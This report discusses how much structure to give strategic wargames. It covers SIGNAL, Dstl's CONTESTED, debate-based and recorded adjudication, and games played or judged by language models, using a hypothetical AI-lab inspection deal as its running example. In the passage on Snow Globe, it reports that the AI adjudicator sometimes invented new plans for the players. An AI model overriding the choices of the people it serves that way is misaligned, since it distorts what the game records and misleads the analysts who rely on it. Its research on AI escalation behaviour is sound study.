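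SIGNAL, a game led by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has human opponents but uses fixed rules instead of an umpire. Three players run fictional countries for five rounds, competing for resources, infrastructure and territory. They play cards with set costs and effects but can negotiate freely. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset of 479 games, 447 of them online. The online version also records the cards and tokens that players put down and then withdrew, so the data include a few of the options they decided against.

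In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used SIGNAL to test whether smaller or more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. Players had only large weapons in 209 games and both kinds in 216. The odds of nuclear use were 2 per cent higher when players had both kinds, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. With this many games, the test would usually have detected a rise of about 11 percentage points, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

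CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* applies a similar approach to AI, reporting on randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival's military use of AI and found no observable effect on strategy. This result rules out only effects large enough to detect with the number of games played.

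### What the numbers cost

Reddie and colleagues describe a tension between a game's usefulness for analysis, its realism and how well it engages players. Each extra option increases the number of games needed for a statistically significant result, but with too few options, players get bored and play carelessly. Matrix games don't limit players' options, so a significant result would take many games.

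SIGNAL's designers gave up a good deal of realism. They used fictional countries because early tests showed that even a superficial resemblance to real ones changed how people played. In the game, building a city takes as long as firing a missile. Many players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, rather than from governments. Some ignored the goals, and a few used nuclear weapons at random.

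Even when players can negotiate freely, they have less freedom than in a matrix game. Reddie and Goldblum report that players made and broke alliances and asked one another for promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Two players could also agree to inspections, but no card would carry them out, so neither side would learn anything from them.

This is a serious loss for AI competition, because the fictional setting removes the details that many arguments depend on, such as the lab's promise and its need for electricity in the inspection game. A designer could replace these details with an abstract "inspection" card, but then the experiment would measure how people respond to the card.

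Large samples do not make different games comparable either. The published SIGNAL figures imply that a player used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games. In the more serious scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, only 9 per cent of teams did. SIGNAL players competed for points over five rounds, and under the rules nuclear weapons cost about as little as other military options. In the crisis wargame, each team played a cabinet and wrote a single plan. Each figure is sound for its own game, but an average of the two would be meaningless.

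The method can affect the result even when the question stays the same. Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people using scenarios based on SIGNAL. Respondents were about three times as likely to recommend nuclear use when they had the specialised weapons, while the game had shown no such clear effect. Survey respondents face no retaliation, which may explain the difference, but the researchers leave the cause open.

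Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, count matrix games among the traditional wargames that explore strategies, and want experimental games to complement them. Ideas from matrix games would become research questions for experimental games. To test one version of such an idea, an experimenter could let the home government choose the inspectors in half of 180 games and compare how often the leading lab delays its model in each half.

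## Adding structure to matrix games and what it costs

An organiser who wants more comparable results can add structure to a matrix game's moves, results, judging or record without going as far as a 180-game experiment. Dstl began with the moves and results. In 2021 it started looking for strategic games that were more repeatable than matrix games but kept some of their flexibility. It also wanted sponsors to be able to run the games without a wargaming expert, even in a crisis. This led to CONTESTED, which Dstl describes as essentially a matrix game with rigid adjudication.

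### A list of moves and a booklet of results

Players in CONTESTED have personal objectives, different starting positions and a long list of actions, and they submit their orders on simple forms. A booklet gives each action's possible effects and chance of success, with a short description of the outcome that an experienced adjudicator can elaborate on. Dstl calls this a "four box" system. If that means four possible results per action, an entry for offering inspections might give a 30 per cent chance of a full agreement, 30 per cent of visits without access to the model, 25 per cent of a refusal and 15 per cent of a public quarrel.

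The booklet removes the umpire's inconsistency, because the same order always has the same odds. The list prompts players to consider subjects outside their own expertise, and the forms leave a record. Experts also reviewed the outcomes before Dstl tested them in play. In a game about AI, this would let a lab's lawyer and a government official argue about the 30 per cent before anyone's plan depends on it.

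This takes a lot of preparation. A list of 60 actions with four results each needs 240 prepared outcomes, or 1,200 if the result also depends on which of five other actors the player is dealing with. Most designers would save work by ignoring some circumstances, so a lab desperate for electricity might respond to the offer the same way as one that has plenty.

Dstl also designed the outcomes to steer play towards some types of situation and away from others. That makes sense in a training game, which has to reach the situation people came to practise. But an analyst can't treat how often crises occur as a finding, because the designers' choices partly determine it.

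Sooner or later, a player will want to do something that isn't on the list. Suppose the list includes "offer inspections", and the trailing government's player wants to let the home government choose the inspectors. Dstl's slides present the list as a guide and give no rule for this case, so an organiser should choose one before play:

- **Use the closest listed action.** The odds stay comparable, but the player gets no credit for the choice of inspectors, which was the point of the move.
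- **Let the adjudicator rule freely.** The move counts in full, but the umpire's judgement returns for exactly the moves that are hardest to judge.
- **Refuse the move and write an entry for the next series of games.** The current series stays comparable, but the most inventive player goes home annoyed.

Refusing is best if somebody will count results across many games. In a single exploratory session, the adjudicator should rule freely.

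A test on AI models suggests how much a fixed list of options can leave out. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight models choose from fixed options in nuclear-policy scenarios, then repeated a sample with "None of the above" added. In escalation scenarios, which had five options, the models rejected the whole list in 12 of 64 answers. In arms control scenarios, where the only options were to cooperate or not, they rejected it in 14 of 24, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The inspection deal is an offer of this kind, so a list with only "cooperate" and "don't cooperate" would leave it out.

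Replacing an alternative with the closest listed action is also difficult. Two experts compared the 40 alternatives from all the scenarios with the listed options. In 20 cases, both chose the option that the same model had usually picked from the original list. In another eight, only one of them did. Human players might reject a list more or less often than AI models, but an organiser could easily find out by adding a "something else" box to the order form.

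Dstl gives no figures comparing CONTESTED's consistency with that of ordinary matrix games. The game seems easy to learn. RUSI's *Introduction to Nuclear Deterrence Wargaming* (2026), an event notice from a London defence think tank, invited early-career nuclear specialists to play a nuclear version and required no wargaming experience.

### Replacing the dice with a debate

In his talk at the Naval War College forum, "Leaving the Matrix Behind", Sepinsky argued for expert debate and compromise over dice. According to Burns and colleagues' summary, one advantage is that everyone hears the debate, so players know why a move failed and can't blame a bad roll.

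Sepinsky recommends this style for small groups, exploratory topics, and games that must move quickly between small events and national strategy. It also suits games where nobody has time to build a model, or where "good enough" is the best answer available. A game about AI competition often meets most of these conditions.

However, compromise can produce an outcome that nobody expects. Suppose half the experts think the leading lab would sign the inspection deal and half think its security staff would block it. They might settle on inspectors who visit but see nothing important, although neither side thought this likely. A dice roll would have produced one of the two outcomes the experts expected. The debate also leaves no record of the odds unless somebody asks for them, so a later reader can't tell a near-certain outcome from one that could easily have gone the other way.

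Other experts playing the same game could well produce a different story, and Sepinsky does not claim otherwise. He says confidence in the story should rise with the number of experts and their knowledge, and that people should believe it as far as they trust the people who created it. A report on a debated game therefore needs to list who took part in each debate.

He also describes practical problems, such as players submitting moves with too little detail or at mismatched levels, which he attributes mostly to limited knowledge. Even experts can't easily work out some effects, such as his example of how losing a satellite constellation would affect forces on the ground. A comparable question in an AI game is how much a lab's research would slow if it lost a third of its computing power. Sepinsky's case rests on the experience of CNA staff, who run 10 to 20 games a year, not on a trial that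 compared debate with dice.

### Open moves with structured judging

Matlin and colleagues treat how much freedom to give the players and how much to give the adjudicator as separate choices. An organiser can therefore leave the players' moves open and add structure only to the judging.

*The Information Warfighter Exercise Wargame* (Paul, Connable and colleagues, 2021) sets out rules of this kind for a US Marine Corps training event. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) describes how the game works. Two teams plan actions, and each team's leader approves or rejects them. The players then argue why an action will succeed, the opposing team rebuts them, judges score the arguments, and dice decide the outcome. Every approved action is therefore argued and judged in the same way. But a cautious leader can reject a strange idea before the opponents or judges hear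 it, which is a serious drawback in a game meant to find new moves.

The handbook particularly recommends a method it calls deliberative adjudication. A rule or simple model produces a provisional result, which the players then discuss before the adjudicator settles the final one. In one game, the provisional result came from a diagram of arrows linking factors such as investment, the local economy, poverty and violence. Players could see how an action on one factor affected the others, and experts could change the arrows if they disagreed with them.

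A diagram for an AI game might link electricity to computing power, computing power to research speed, and research speed to a rival's fear of falling behind. If the trailing government cut off the lab's electricity, everyone would start from the same estimate of the effects. A common starting number also made Epstein's AI judges more consistent. The discussion takes time, though, and players may never consider a factor that the diagram omits. According to the handbook, participants found the method engaging and easy to explain, but that is not evidence that two groups would reach the same result.

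Organisers can also build tables from earlier play. In the Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, which began in 2003, students repeatedly fight two or three baseline scenarios. Burns and colleagues report that the programme's semi-rigid tables draw on exercises, real operations, intelligence and a book of assessments from previous student games. Craig Koerner of the programme says that after many repeats, certain things work and certain things don't.

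AI games could build up a similar book of precedents. If an umpire gave an inspection offer a 50 per cent chance in March, the next umpire could start from 50 and explain any change. The danger is that the book would consist almost entirely of earlier opinions, so an umpire's guess about a lab could become a rule just because people keep copying it. Halsey Alfa, by contrast, can check its tables against exercises and operations.

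### A record that somebody else can check

Keeping good records reduces openness less than any of these changes, because players can still propose what they like. Epstein describes a problem that CNA researchers called the "hand wave", in which umpires let events break a game's rules because they haven't kept track of their own assumptions. Umpires can avoid this by writing down the main assumptions behind each ruling.

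For the inspection deal, an entry might read: "The estimate is 50 per cent, because the lab needs electricity but its security staff fear copying. This assumes the staff can veto the deal. The estimate would be 70 per cent if independent engineers vetted the inspectors." The last sentence is the most useful, because the next umpire can use it to decide when to rule differently.

If each entry takes two minutes, a game with 36 rulings needs 72 minutes of writing. At Mouat's limit of half an hour a turn, six turns take three hours, so the writing would make the game 40 per cent longer if one person did everything. A separate note-taker avoids most of the delay. The UK Ministry of Defence also accepts that not every action needs detailed adjudication, so entries for routine moves could give just the odds and a few words.

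The handbook recommends recording how confident the adjudicators are and assigning a red team to challenge both the process and the results. It also suggests rotating adjudicators between games. Rotation can expose one adjudicator's fixed belief but not a belief they all share, and each new adjudicator has to learn the game. If each adjudicator handles only two or three games, differences between them could also be due to chance.

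It also recommends adjudicating with several techniques and comparing the results. Agreement should raise confidence, while disagreement shows the range of possible outcomes. The inspection deal came out at 83, 70 and 50 per cent under three methods, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any one figure. But agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because all three methods start from the same players' arguments.

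The handbook then lets organisers select the most appropriate outcome, and it has the game controller ensure that outcomes support the game's objectives. This is risky in analytical games because a controller who has seen several results can choose the one that keeps the story on course, perhaps without noticing. The organiser should say beforehand which technique will decide the move and record the other results only for comparison.

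### What a report should say about its adjudication

Epstein proposes that anyone who relies on AI judges publish a short "adjudication statement". Most of it applies equally well to a matrix game with a human umpire:

| Item | What a report on an AI competition game would give |
|---|---|
| Method | Free, semi-rigid or rigid, and whether umpires could answer "not sure" |
| Adjudicator | The umpires' backgrounds, or the exact AI model and settings |
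| Instructions | The guidance umpires had and the order of the moves |
| Agreement | How many rulings a second adjudicator would change |
| Adjudicator's share | How much of the result depends on judgement |
| Human audit | Who checked the rulings, how many, and how often they disagreed |
| Rulings behind each conclusion | For example, "treaties fail" rests on four rulings |
| Noise floor | How many rulings the same adjudicator changes on a second attempt |

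Epstein says organisers can fill in everything except the noise floor from records they already keep. This is optimistic, because a human audit and a second adjudicator's rulings also require new work. Epstein's own statement shows that there was no human audit and that nobody recorded the AI models' exact versions or settings. It still supports the case for such statements, because readers can see what is missing.

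The count of rulings behind each conclusion is the most useful item for the effort it takes. An analyst lists the rulings that could have changed the conclusion if they had gone the other way. Suppose the analyst concludes that inspections delayed the leading lab, and this depends on three successes in one game: the lab accepts the deal, the inspectors find a fault, and the board agrees to wait. If an umpire's noise floor is 16 per cent and changes are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of those rulings would change on a second attempt.

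Epstein also suggests separating a fixed ledger from the judged results. The ledger covers whatever people can check mechanically, such as resources spent and commitments kept, and the adjudicator judges only the rest. If judgement accounts for 15 points of a 100-point score, changing the adjudicator can move the score by at most 15 points. That is still enough to reverse the result if one lab is 5 points ahead of another, or 5 points short of a threshold for releasing its model.

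In an AI game, the ledger could record each lab's chips, money, electricity and signed promises, which would stop a player from spending the same computing power twice. But many entries in a matrix game begin as an umpire's rulings. For example, the ledger may correctly show that inspectors are in the data centre when they are there only because an umpire gave the deal certain odds and the dice roll succeeded. An analyst should therefore trace each entry to its source before calculating the adjudicator's share, or the game will seem more objective than it was.

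### Language models and cheap repeats

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, seem to offer a way around the shortage of games. They can read a situation and respond in ordinary language, so they can play or adjudicate without a preset list of moves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that planners can run many more simulations with them than with people alone.

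*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes an early version of this, Snow Globe, which was released as free software. Each AI player received a written personality and the history of the game, then wrote a plan. Another AI model combined the players' plans into a story of what happened next. Telling it to "include unexpected consequences" was enough to add events that nobody had planned. Snow Globe ran an exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people takes 20 minutes or more.

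Hogan and Brennen also ran a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders were doves, 4 times when one was a hawk, and 14 times when both were hawks. The gap between 1 and 4 could easily be chance, but the rise from 4 to 14 is too large to be chance. That rise is unsurprising because the instructions told doves to avoid war at all costs and hawks to pursue their goals even if that meant starting one. Hogan and Brennen warned against trusting the raw probabilities. The AI adjudicator also sometimes invented new plans for the players, a serious fault in a game meant to reveal what players would do.

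A later paper, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), tested whether five models gave the same advice twice. All five gave answers that differed in much more than wording. They were more consistent when responding to a specific incident than to a general crisis, possibly because fewer responses to an incident made sense. If so, games with AI players face the same trade-off between open choices and repeatable answers as games with human players.

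Fixed options don't guarantee consistency either. Jensen and colleagues put about 9,500 prompts to each of their eight models five times. All five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek's model to 72 per cent for Google's Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others, which a single run of each prompt would not have shown.

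Changes in the set-up also changed the advice. When the models advised North Korea, they chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the United States in the same situations. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models often cited those policies. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points, and the increase was clear in three of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

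The players' goals may matter even more. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis. In the first two versions, the players set their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so the instruction's effect is more a hypothesis than a result. It is still an obvious warning for designers of AI race games, since telling each lab to "win the race" may itself cause the racing.

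These tests cover nuclear crises, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the model versions they used. Organisers of AI race games should run the same checks on their own games by repeating prompts, renaming the countries, rewording the goals and changing the language.

### Why a thousand consistent runs can still be wrong

League and Dawson compare repeated runs of one model to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The measured weight is very precise but still too high.

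Suppose real labs would accept an inspection deal half the time, but a model playing the lab accepts it 70 per cent of the time. Twenty runs produce about 14 acceptances, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so the true figure is just within range. A thousand runs shrink the margin to 3 points, so the range no longer includes the true figure and the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

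Using several models helps with errors that differ between them. If m models each play n times, the typical error of their average is roughly:

error² ≈ shared bias² + B / (number of models, m) + W / (total runs, m × n)

B measures how much the models' underlying rates differ, and W measures how much results vary between runs of one model. Suppose the average rate of escalation is 15 per cent and the models typically differ from it by 5 points. Then B is 5 × 5 = 25 and W is about 15 × 85 = 1,275, both in squared percentage points. Leaving aside shared bias, a thousand runs of one model give an estimate with a typical error of 5.1 points, and splitting the same number of runs evenly among five models cuts the error to 2.5 points.

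But if all five models share a bias of 20 points, the typical error is 20 or 21 points either way. Models trained on much of the same text could well share such a bias. League and Dawson report that in their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. There is no historical AI race for models to reproduce, but their training text probably includes many essays predicting one.

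Choosing the most consistent model to play a government does not guarantee sound advice. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models in escalation scenarios, but it also chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

To detect a bias that the models share, researchers have to compare them with something other than models. League and Dawson suggest human players, historical cases and mathematically optimal play. All three are imperfect for an AI race because human players may not behave like lab executives, past technology races differ from this one, and real leaders don't always play optimally. The comparisons could still reveal that a model accepts every treaty or never gives way.

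League and Dawson agree with Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie that games played only by AI models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight a war. They still think these games are worth studying, because people will probably make future decisions with AI advice. Their first proposed experiment would compare free moves with moves chosen from a menu, and self-chosen goals with assigned ones, over a few hundred runs of one fixed model. The results would also help anyone deciding how much structure to give AI players.

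### Playing the open game first

Many of the drawbacks of structure come from adding it before anyone knows which moves matter. Dstl suggests using more structured games or other methods to explore the variables that a matrix game has identified.

The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook gives an example, a series of events designed for the headquarters of NATO's Allied Rapid Reaction Corps. It starts with a day of talks and a simple teaching game. An open matrix game then produces ideas to use in more structured games, and the series ends with a large military exercise. The headquarters never ran the series because of the war in Ukraine, so there are no results to assess.

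For the inspection deal, the sequence could go like this:

1. Several groups play the open game, and a note-taker records every move and the reasons for it. The records suggest variables such as who chooses the inspectors, whether the trailing government gets the model, and how badly the lab needs electricity.
2. The designer picks one or two variables, writes a list of actions and prepares the outcomes. AI models play this version a few hundred times to find missing rules, impossible combinations and options that nobody ever chooses.
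3. People play the structured game. The home government chooses the inspectors in half of the games, and everything else stays the same.
4. A modeller adds inspections to a formal race model and checks which assumptions would produce the same effect.

In the second step, AI models are useful even if they play nothing like real leaders, because the designer is only looking for faults in the rules. The fourth step needs more caution. Participants at the Naval War College forum agreed that wargames can supply data for detailed models, but an umpire's estimate of 50 per cent is still an opinion when it is used as a model input. The modeller should also try 20 and 80 per cent and report whether the result changes.

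This sequence can fail if the first groups overlook something, because hundreds of structured games won't reveal what the list leaves out. The "something else" box provides a check. If players use it for a third of their orders, the list is too narrow, and the designer should go back to the open game before counting anything.

It is not yet known how much discovery is lost when a given amount of structure is added. Epstein predicts that more specific instructions will make AI judges agree more often but miss more legitimate behaviour that the instructions don't cover. In the proposed test, researchers would plant such behaviour in a medical evaluation, vary how detailed the instructions are, and count how often the judges notice it. For an AI game, researchers could similarly present an inspection offer that the rules don't list to several umpires, some with a long rulebook and some with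 a short one, and compare how many in each group let it succeed.
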